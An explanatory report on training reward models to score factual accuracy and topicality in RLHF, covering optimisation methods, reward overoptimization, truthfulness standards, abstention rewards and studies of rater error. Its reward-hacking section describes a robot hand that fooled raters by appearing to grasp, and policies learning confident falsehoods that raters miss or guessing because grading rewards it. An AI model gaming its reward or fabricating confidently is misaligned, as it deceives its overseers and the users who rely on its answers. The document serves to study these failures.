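# Factual accuracy and staying on topic as reward-model targets for language models

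## Background: how a reward model trains a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment (a "token"), and it writes answers by choosing one token after another. A reward model is a second model that takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number, higher for better answers. In training, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the scores come from human judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

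Most reward models learn which answers people prefer overall. Developers can also train a reward model to score a narrower quality, such as accuracy (the degree to which the claims in an answer are true, under a stated standard of evidence) or topicality (how closely the answer addresses the question). A language model that has had only its first round of training is unreliable on both.

### Why a text predictor repeats falsehoods

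Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions meant to draw out popular misconceptions. They asked four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model's answer, that you smash a mirror, was useless. The second largest model's answer was that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces. The answer from the largest, which has 175 billion adjustable parameters, was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

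The largest model gave the worst answer because it was the best at predicting text. Training had pushed GPT-3 to assign high probability to text that people write, and people who write about smashing mirrors often mention seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely under the training text. They contrast this with errors from incompetence, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 for 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). A better text predictor should make fewer errors like the arithmetic one but produce more imitative falsehoods. However, Lin and colleagues tried many of their questions on the largest GPT-3 while writing them, so some of its poor performance may come from how the questions were selected.

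The model may still be able to give the true answer. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog essay, imagines a follow-up question asking whether it is true that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. The same model would plausibly answer no, since texts that raise the question mostly debunk the superstition. This is a thought experiment, but the reasoning is sound. Both replies are good predictions of text, and which one the model gives depends on how the question is worded.

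GPT-3 is long obsolete, but today's assistants all still begin as text predictors and then go through a great deal of further training before anyone uses them.

### The training pipeline

Pretraining comes first. The model starts with random parameters and works through an enormous collection of documents. At each token, the training algorithm penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the token that came next. This penalty does not depend on whether the document is true. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens this way, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026).

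The pretraining objective also doesn't measure whether a continuation answers a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B continues the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly names George W. Bush, but then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009, nearly all of which is off topic.

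Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the format of an answer. People write good answers to sample prompts, and developers train the model further on those answers, with the same next-token penalty as in pretraining. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the standard recipe (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Open recipes have since grown to around a million examples, most of them written by other models. The model is still learning by imitation, so if the person writing the demonstrations believes that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, the model learns that too.

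Next, developers collect comparisons, because picking the better of two answers takes less work than writing a good one. For each of about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues had raters (people paid to score or compare answers) rank four to nine answers, following written instructions. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

The reward model learns from those pairs. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that returns a single number. Write $r_w$ for the score of the answer the rater preferred and $r_l$ for the score of the other. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a rater prefers the first:

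$$P(w \text{ preferred to } l) = \sigma(r_w - r_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

The training loss for the pair is minus the logarithm of that probability:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the other 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.73, the sigmoid of 1. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of 0.73, which is 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss, so the pairs it ranks in the wrong order change the scores most.

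This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. A score of 1.2 therefore doesn't mean an answer is true, and when both answers are false, the rater still picks one of them. The loss also doesn't depend on why the rater chose an answer, so training treats a pair decided on a factual error the same way as a pair decided on tone.

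Last comes optimisation of the policy, which is the name for the language model while it trains against the score. The policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts and the algorithm raises their expected score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

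Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the ideal policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

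The mirror example illustrates the effect of $\beta$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model gives the bad-luck answer 80% of the time and a plain "the glass breaks" 20% of the time, and that the reward model scores them 0.2 and 1.2. With $\beta$ at 1, the plain answer rises only to 40%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the bad-luck answer appears about once in 5,500 answers. A stronger penalty therefore preserves more of the starting model's habits, including false ones, and gives the reward model less influence.

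The reward model normally gives a whole answer a single score. If one sentence out of ten is false, the training algorithm has no direct way to penalize only that sentence.

Training recipes have changed a lot since 2022. Lambert describes leading models going through many rounds of training. For mathematics and programming, developers now often replace the learned score with a program that checks the result. One such scheme, which Zeng and colleagues reproduce, gives 2 points for an answer that matches the known solution and deducts 1.5 for one that doesn't. Open-ended questions about history or medicine seldom come with a stored solution, so a learned score for accuracy is still useful for them.

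### Optimisation methods

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) compares each answer's score with an expected score. It makes the answer's tokens more likely if the score is higher than expected and less likely if it is lower, with a limit on how far a single update can go. An extra network, the critic, predicts the expected score. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the critic is often as large as the model being trained.

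*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which removes the critic. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the policy, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This does not change the policy's parameters, though developers can fine-tune the policy on the selected answers afterwards.

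Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on ranked pairs. It uses the pairwise loss above, but replaces each answer's score with $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that answer to the starting model's.

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) trains on single answers labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. It makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely relative to the starting model. It weights gains and losses by a curve from psychological research on how people value them.

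PPO, GRPO and best-of-n use a reward model (or another source of scores) directly, while DPO uses ranked answers and KTO uses labelled ones. In practice, DPO and KTO can also use a reward model indirectly, to produce the rankings or labels beforehand.

DPO is simple, but its loss doesn't rule out answers that nobody has rated. Zeng and colleagues give a toy case with three possible answers, where the starting model never produces the third and raters have compared only the first two. A policy can reach the lowest possible DPO loss and still put substantial probability on the third answer. With a reward model and the drift penalty, the ideal policy never produces that answer, because it multiplies the starting model's probability, which is zero. This seems a real worry for factual accuracy, because the unrated answer could be a new falsehood.

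### Reward hacking

Training moves a policy towards whatever scores well, and a reward model fitted to a limited set of comparisons is bound to overrate some answers. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what the designers wanted it to measure. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Part of the effect is statistical. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus random error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better than average, because selecting high scores also selects errors that raise the score. This reduces the gain in quality but does no harm, since quality still rises with the score.

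The trouble is that quality can actually fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large "gold" reward model standing in for human raters. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. The gold score first rose and then declined, even as the score under optimisation kept climbing. For best-of-n the curve followed

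$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty's) and $R$ peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000, which makes it more than a curve drawn through known points. Larger reward models and more comparisons helped. The drift penalty helped less than one might hope: it acted like stopping early, with no better gold score for a given amount of drift, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

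How far optimisation can safely go depends on the amount of comparison data, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their analysis, the gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted drift. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, more drift brings no further gain and risks harm. Because the limit is logarithmic, ten times as many comparisons extend the useful drift by only about 2.3 units. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, fit the formula closely. They also cite earlier work that found the same rise and fall in methods without a reward model, so using DPO does not avoid the problem.

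Both studies define quality as the gold model's score, so they leave out the raters' own errors, which may be the worse problem for factual accuracy. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is good. They cite a robot hand that researchers trained from flat images to grasp an object. It learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping to the raters. The textual equivalent is a confident, plausible falsehood that the rater doesn't catch. Astral Codex Ten adds that "say what the rater believes" and "tell the truth" fit the training data equally well when no answers are mislabelled, but even one mislabelled answer makes the first rule fit better.

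### Truthfulness, honesty, calibration and support

Several properties go by the name of "truth" in this literature, and a reward for one can miss the others.

Truthfulness depends on whether a model's statements match the facts, while honesty depends on whether they match what the model itself takes to be true. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "no comment" would be perfectly truthful. A model that took the mirror superstition for fact would be honest but untruthful in repeating it. Honesty is much harder to check, because someone first has to establish what the model takes to be true. Ouyang and colleagues name honesty as a goal but evaluate truthfulness instead.

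A model is calibrated if about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely are true, and likewise at other confidence levels. A model can be calibrated without knowing much. If half the statements in a list are true, a model that answers "50%" to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone tell the true statements from the false ones.

An answer is supported by a source if it matches what the source says, whether or not it is true. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied input, Ouyang and colleagues found material absent from that input in 21% of InstructGPT's answers, against 41% for GPT-3. Some of that material may well have been true. Conversely, a book of folklore can fully support the false claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

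### Why accuracy and topicality look easy

Accuracy and topicality seem more concrete than "helpfulness", the usual target. Helpfulness combines tone, length, completeness and correctness, and each rater decides how much weight to give each one, so raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. Zeng and colleagues construct a case with three raters, each consistent, in which a majority prefers the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No assignment of scores to the answers can reproduce these majority preferences.

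Accuracy shouldn't have this problem, because evidence can settle a disagreement between raters about, for example, whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck. Topicality seems even simpler to judge, since a rater needs only the question and the answer. Testing whether the two targets are this simple requires defining them precisely enough for raters to apply, then observing how a policy behaves when trained on the resulting score.

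## Deciding what counts as an accurate answer

Before anyone can train a reward model for accuracy, someone has to write down how to score an answer. In 2022 Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher and co-author of *TruthfulQA*, asked for research on this problem. He wanted a procedure that takes a piece of text and its context and returns a number for how accurate the text is. He set three requirements:

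1. People can feasibly carry the procedure out.
2. It is as unambiguous as possible, so that different people reach the same score, apart from a few unavoidable judgement calls.
3. Selecting texts with high scores leads to good outcomes, compared with using other procedures.

The second requirement matters for training because raters who interpret the rules differently produce inconsistent labels, which make the reward model worse and the raters' work harder to check. It's easy to meet the first two requirements and still fail the third. For example, a rule that every sentence must appear in one particular encyclopedia would be feasible and unambiguous, but a policy trained on it would learn to recite the encyclopedia.

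### One answer, three scores

Suppose a user asks who first climbed Mount Everest, and the model answers, "Edmund Hillary first climbed Mount Everest, the biggest mountain in the world, in 1953. The climb from his last camp took about five hours." The answer contains three claims, about the first ascent, the size of the mountain and how long the final climb took. Here is how the answer fares under three reasonable standards.

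| Standard | Finding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer: 1 if no claim is literally false, otherwise 0 | Hillary did reach the summit in 1953, Everest is the highest mountain, and the final climb did take about five hours | 1 |
| Claim by claim: the share of claims that a given encyclopedia entry supports | The entry covers the ascent and the mountain's height but not the length of the climb | 2/3 |
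| Whole answer: 1 if no claim is false or misleading, otherwise 0 | The answer leaves out Tenzing Norgay, who reached the summit with Hillary | 0 |

The facts here are undisputed, but the scores differ because each standard has different rules for what to score, what evidence to use and how to treat an omission.

### Whole answers or single claims

Scoring the whole answer as right or wrong is simple, but it penalizes longer answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, a one-claim answer passes 95% of the time and a twenty-claim answer only 36%. A policy trained on this score would learn to make very few claims.

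Scoring each claim and taking the average removes that pressure but creates pressure to pad answers with obvious truths. An answer with one true claim and one false claim scores 50%, and adding eight true claims raises the score to 90% without correcting the false one. In *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards of AI truthfulness, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) warn about such padding and suggest combining several measures.

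They also worry that averaging can make many slightly inaccurate claims count the same as one outright lie. To address this, they give each claim an accuracy between 0 and 1 and count its falsity as $(1 - \text{accuracy})^a$. Ten claims of accuracy 0.9 then count as much as one complete falsehood when $a = 1$, but only a hundredth as much when $a = 3$.

Scoring by claim also requires someone to split the answer into claims. Evans and colleagues would do this separately from the checking, so that every evaluator judges the same list. Each claim must keep its context, since "the climb took five hours" means little without the sentence before it.

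### True, or supported by a source

Raters can manage to check claims against a fixed set of sources. This was part of the appeal of WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web before answering and so gave raters references to check. Raters have more difficulty deciding how to rate a claim that the sources don't mention.

If raters count unsupported claims as false, the Everest answer loses marks for a true statement about the length of the climb, and the policy learns to stay within its sources. Penalizing some true statements seems the safer mistake for training, because ignoring unsupported claims would let the policy invent details without penalty.

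### Vague, disputed, hedged and misleading statements

The claim "Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is ambiguous, because Everest is the tallest mountain above sea level but doesn't have the largest volume. Evans and colleagues would score such a claim under each interpretation and weight each score by how likely a listener is to understand the claim that way. If 90% of listeners take "biggest" to mean tallest, the claim scores 0.9. A vague statement such as "it will happen around 2pm" can also score between 0 and 1, depending on how close it is to the truth.

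Disputed questions need different treatment because evaluators may not be able to settle them. For a question such as whether minimum wage laws raise unemployment, Evans and colleagues suggest penalising an unqualified assertion in either direction and accepting a suitably tentative one that mentions the disagreement. The same rule would let a model suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

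Models may attach caveats to everything. Evans and colleagues expect users to find this irritating, which would give developers a reason to avoid it. That may hold in a market, but a reward model for accuracy doesn't penalize irritating answers. If a caveat protects a claim from being marked false and doesn't lower the reward, training will produce caveats everywhere. The specification therefore needs to penalize hedging, or the developer needs a second reward that does.

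In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, posted around the time of his request, Hilton describes a target that addresses this. The model should express uncertainty about claims that might not be true, but it should not typically hedge when most people would find hedging unreasonable. Of the claims it doesn't hedge, 99.9% should be acceptable in ordinary use, a figure he calls indicative.

Misleading omissions are harder still to judge, because doing so requires estimating what the reader will end up believing. Evans and colleagues therefore leave them out of their main standard and rely on follow-up questions instead. A user who suspects an omission could ask whether a day of independent research would change their mind, and a truthful system would have to say so if it would.

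This defence is reasonable in conversation, but a reward model usually scores a single answer with no follow-up question, so the Everest answer would get full marks. Developers could have another model ask follow-up questions during scoring, similar to a test that Evans and colleagues propose for whole systems, but each score would take more compute.

### Negligent falsehoods

The central standard in *Truthful AI* is avoiding "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this.

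Both parts of the definition fix a problem with simply banning falsehoods. Evaluators don't always know what is false, so the standard refers to what is *likely* to be false. It also requires negligence, because it seems unfair to penalise a system for a claim that all the evidence supported at the time, even if a later discovery showed it was false. Evaluators therefore use everything known now to decide whether a claim is likely to be false, but judge negligence by the information the system had or should have had.

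Evans and colleagues considered requiring honesty instead. They note that it is hard to establish what a system believes, and that if training rewards both honesty and stating a useful falsehood, a system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

Evaluators could judge whether a statement is negligent by comparing it with what other systems say in the same situation. Evans and colleagues imagine an AI hat seller claiming that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if nearly every comparable system would give a more truthful answer or say "I don't know". Evaluators would not consider how capable the hat seller is, because otherwise companies could escape blame by deploying systems that seem weak. But the method fails if all the systems in a field have the same incentive to mislead.

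Hilton adopted the standard because he wanted to study negligent falsehoods, which a model could have avoided. Other false statements may just reflect a lack of knowledge. He also thought it realistic to demand that a model almost never state negligent falsehoods, whereas anyone can find ordinary errors by probing the limits of what it knows.

Hilton concedes that this standard is more ambiguous than plain falsehood, because a rater has to judge what a system could have worked out as well as whether the claim is true. He proposes targeting falsehoods that are *plausibly* negligent and accepting that some effort will go into making models more knowledgeable. This is sensible for a research programme, but it is hard to reconcile with his own requirement that scoring be as unambiguous as possible.

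*TruthfulQA* uses a simpler and stricter standard. Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, whether or not the model could have known better. Claims that hold only within a tradition or belief system count as false. They score informativeness separately, by whether the answer provides information that helps with the question. If the question is what happens when you smash a mirror, "the glass breaks" scores well on both measures. "No comment" is truthful but uninformative, and "seven years of bad luck" is informative in form but false.

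Two separate scores work well for reporting results, but training a policy usually requires a single number. Someone therefore has to decide how much reward a refusal to answer should get.

### The price of an abstention

Let $r_+$ be the reward for a correct answer, $r_-$ the reward for a wrong one and $r_0$ the reward for abstaining, for example with "I don't know". If the policy's answer has probability $p$ of being correct, answering pays when its expected reward exceeds the reward for abstaining:

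$$p\,r_+ + (1-p)\,r_- > r_0$$

Rearranging gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{r_0 - r_-}{r_+ - r_-}$$

Ordinary test grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including declining to answer. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore zero, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right.

KnowRL, a reinforcement learning method for factual accuracy, gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If $p$ is the probability that the model's answer is correct, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $2p - (1-p) > 1$, or $p > 2/3$. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses +1, 0 and −1, so the condition becomes $p - (1-p) > 0$, or $p > 1/2$.

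| Reward scheme | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthRL, abstention penalised | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 1/4 |
| TruthRL, standard | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 |
| TruthRL, abstention rewarded | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 3/4 |

These three rewards affect the choice only through the threshold they set. Subtracting 1 from each of KnowRL's values gives +1, 0 and −2, which looks harsher but sets the same threshold. Wei and colleagues train with GRPO, which standardises the scores within each group of answers, so shifting or rescaling all three rewards would not change the training.

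Policies abstain more often when the reward for abstaining is higher. When Wei and colleagues raised that reward from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, the share of abstentions rose from 15% to 24% to 34%.

This arithmetic also weakens the case for judging negligence during training. Suppose the evidence makes a certain kind of claim 95% likely to be true, and one such claim turns out false. Making that claim wasn't negligent, but TruthRL's standard reward still deducts a point. Over many such claims, the policy's average reward is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, compared with 0 for abstaining, so training still favors making them. Raters can therefore judge only whether a claim is false, which is easier than judging negligence, because the training algorithm averages over many claims. Negligence matters more when a regulator or customer has to decide whether a single answer was acceptable.

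The right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry might kill someone, while one about an acronym does little damage.

### Does ordinary grading teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models state confident falsehoods partly because the field grades them like students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

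Their account starts with pretraining. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people, and a model can't infer the ones it hasn't learned. In a simplified setting, they prove that a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

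Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Their proof is the zero-threshold argument from the previous section. When an abstention earns nothing and a correct answer earns something, abstaining is never the best choice, however unlikely the answer is to be correct. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its rubric an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a fabrication.

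*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same paper, gives a real example. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

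The 2026 version also includes an experiment with four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for every model but also reduced correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

They propose writing the grading rule into the question. The instructions could tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 version lists 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that knows the rule can use the penalty to decide whether to guess. This would work for a training reward too, since a developer could vary the stated threshold from prompt to prompt.

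*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) broadly agrees with the argument but points out that it is strongest for multiple-choice questions. With four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average. On an open-ended question, guessing helps little unless the model has some information about the answer. A random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and an invented dissertation title has almost none. Ordinary grading therefore barely rewards inventing a title, but it doesn't penalize it either, so a habit left over from pretraining can survive.

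A second objection is that developers mostly use benchmarks to test models, and testing a model does not itself change its parameters. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers choose data, methods and models according to test scores. This is plausible, but their proof doesn't establish how much of the problem these choices explain. The evidence is better where the grading rule is also the training reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced TruthRL's three-valued reward with one that treated abstentions as errors, abstentions fell almost to zero.

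A third problem, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that real answers don't divide neatly into correct, incorrect and "I don't know". "Sometime in autumn" is a useful partial answer to a question about a birthday, and a biography with one wrong date is much better than one that is wrong throughout. The threshold calculation is straightforward for short questions with one answer. In longer answers, a policy can also leave out a doubtful claim and keep the rest, and whether this earns a higher reward depends on how the specification scores omissions.

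### Who settles contested questions

Somebody has to decide what counts as true when raters disagree. Evans and colleagues take ideas from courts, which let each side present its case and appeal; Wikipedia, which draws on many people's expertise and updates quickly; and prediction markets, which pay people for being right. They would have evaluators publish their reasoning in at least some cases and treat many judgements as provisional, because a mistaken ruling could otherwise stop AI systems from ever repeating a true claim. They also worry that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship or propaganda.

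Carefully investigating every statement would take far too much work. Evans and colleagues suggest using a quick procedure to predict the result of a thorough one, and running the thorough one only when the prediction is uncertain. A reward model for accuracy is well suited to making these predictions, and expert panels or well-informed juries can judge the uncertain cases.

In his 2022 request, Hilton preferred to work on the procedure first and decide later whose judgement to use. Most statements aren't politically sensitive, so better rules would improve most scores whoever applied them. He took Wikipedia as evidence that clear rules can increase trust, and suggested hiding political markers from raters so that they judge the evidence without knowing which side it favours. This order seems right, although clear rules won't remove a bias that all the raters share.

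Evans and colleagues want evaluators to understand any important topic at least as well as the system they are judging. Otherwise, evaluators must either penalise claims they can't check, which wastes the system's knowledge, or accept them, which lets the system say anything they can't check. In 2021, Evans and colleagues wrote that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost all questions. That is no longer a safe assumption, and raters increasingly need help from other AI systems.

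A training reward can avoid taking a side in many disputes. For example, whether minimum wages reduce employment is contested, but raters can check whether a model correctly reports what surveys of economists have found and whether it states its own conclusion more confidently than the evidence allows. The model could still cite surveys selectively, so raters would also have to check for missing evidence.

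## Having people score accuracy

A written standard for accuracy is useful for training only if raters can apply it to thousands of answers. Developers usually hire contractors to do this and pay them by the hour or by the task.

### What a rater has to do

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, give an example with two answers to a question about what inspired the design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Both answers are two paragraphs long and read like an encyclopedia. One gives the tower nine storeys and blames its lean on an unstable foundation "and possibly sabotage". The other gives it eight storeys and blames the soil. The second is more accurate, but to establish that properly a rater would have to do the following:

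1. Split each answer into claims. The first answer contains more than twenty, from the name of the architect to the number of visitors a year.
2. Restore the context of each claim, so that "nine stories" becomes a claim about this tower.
3. Find a source for each claim and decide whether to trust it.
4. Decide whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
5. Combine the results into a score or a choice between the two answers, following the rules on vagueness, hedging and omissions.

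At two minutes per claim, checking the first answer alone would take more than 40 minutes, and raters rarely get that long. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to look for several kinds of error in pairs of answers, using Wikipedia or Google to check the facts. The crowdworkers earned £0.60 per pair and a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

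More time would help only if the rater had a practical way to check the answer. Someone who can't read a programming language can't tell whether a piece of code works, and may judge its style instead. Some claims are easy to understand but have no obvious source. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) gives the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". This is surely true, but to prove it, a rater would have to check every president's occupations.

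A rater who can't check a claim still has to submit a rating, and may fall back on fluency, detail and confidence because they can be noticed without research.

### What an overall preference leaves out

Hosking and colleagues measured how much factual errors matter when raters give a single overall score. They collected 900 texts, some written by four language models and some by people, for three tasks: summarising news, describing products and answering how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual errors, irrelevant material and refusals. A different group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

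The researchers then used the errors to predict the overall scores with a Lasso regression, a linear model that sets weak effects to zero. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of material in the request lowered it much less. A policy trained on such scores would therefore tend to be penalized more for declining to answer than for making something up.

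People may care about factual errors more than this regression suggests. The error marks came from crowdworkers too, and they agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Unreliable marks make any effect look smaller. Still, even raters who care a lot about errors can't penalize the ones they don't notice.

The crowdworkers also had trouble judging accuracy separately from whether an answer stayed on topic. To check that they were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced an answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant but also as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters first form a general impression, which then influences everything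 else they mark.

### Confident answers seem more accurate

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to write assertively, cautiously, in simple language or in complex language. They collected 1,500 answers, including some written without such an instruction. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

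| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

With no instruction about tone, the crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did. When the answers were assertive, they reported about a tenth as many. Assertiveness made the crowdworkers report half as many errors, but it may not have made the answers less accurate. The researchers' sample has only about 60 answers for each tone, so the difference between their error rates, 20.3% and 24.6%, amounts to roughly two answers.

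The crowdworkers reported more errors in cautious answers, while the researchers found fewer. Hosking and colleagues note that these answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Complex language had no clear effect on how the crowdworkers judged factual accuracy.

The researchers knew what they were testing and don't claim that their own marks are unbiased, but bias seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between 4% and 20%. The models are long out of date, but the result is mainly about the raters.

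Hosking and colleagues found that more assertive answers received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that raters reward confidence, or that good answers simply sound more confident. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. The researchers treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the two models differ in other ways.

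### Finding planted errors

The Pisa answers come from a test in which the researchers knew the right choice in advance. Findeis and colleagues took 100 prompts that call for long factual answers and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answer each one twice, in five or eight sentences. They then put one to three errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, into one of the two answers and tried not to change the style. They corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other answer.

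Three annotators compared every pair. On average, they called 18% of the pairs a tie. When they chose an answer, they agreed with the known truth 76.83% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Counting ties, they picked the more accurate answer in about 63% of judgements and the less accurate one in about 19%.

This is better than the crowdworkers' record in the previous experiment, but the tasks differ. These annotators only had to choose between two answers, one of which always contained a planted error. Both answers also came from the same model, so tone was less likely to mislead them. However, some of the "wrong" choices may have been reasonable, because the annotators gave general preferences and the supposedly better answer could contain unnoticed errors. With only 100 pairs and three annotators, the figure is a rough guide to how well non-experts do. For comparison,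 a GPT-4o judge that could search the web reached about 80%.

### How a rater's mistake becomes a reward

Suppose 70% of raters prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one. Let $d$ be the false answer's score minus the true answer's score. Under the pairwise loss that reward models usually train on, the average loss for this pair is

$$L(d) = -0.7\,\log \sigma(d) - 0.3\,\log \sigma(-d)$$

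The slope of this function is $\sigma(d) - 0.7$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 0.7$. Solving for $d$ gives

$$d = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The reward model does best, by its own training objective, when it scores the false answer 0.85 higher.

Hiring more raters who make the same mistake only makes the estimate of 0.85 more precise. A majority vote makes the error worse. If three raters judge the pair independently, the false answer wins the vote 78% of the time, and the gap in scores grows to about 1.29. Majority votes are useful when most raters are right and the rest make scattered mistakes.

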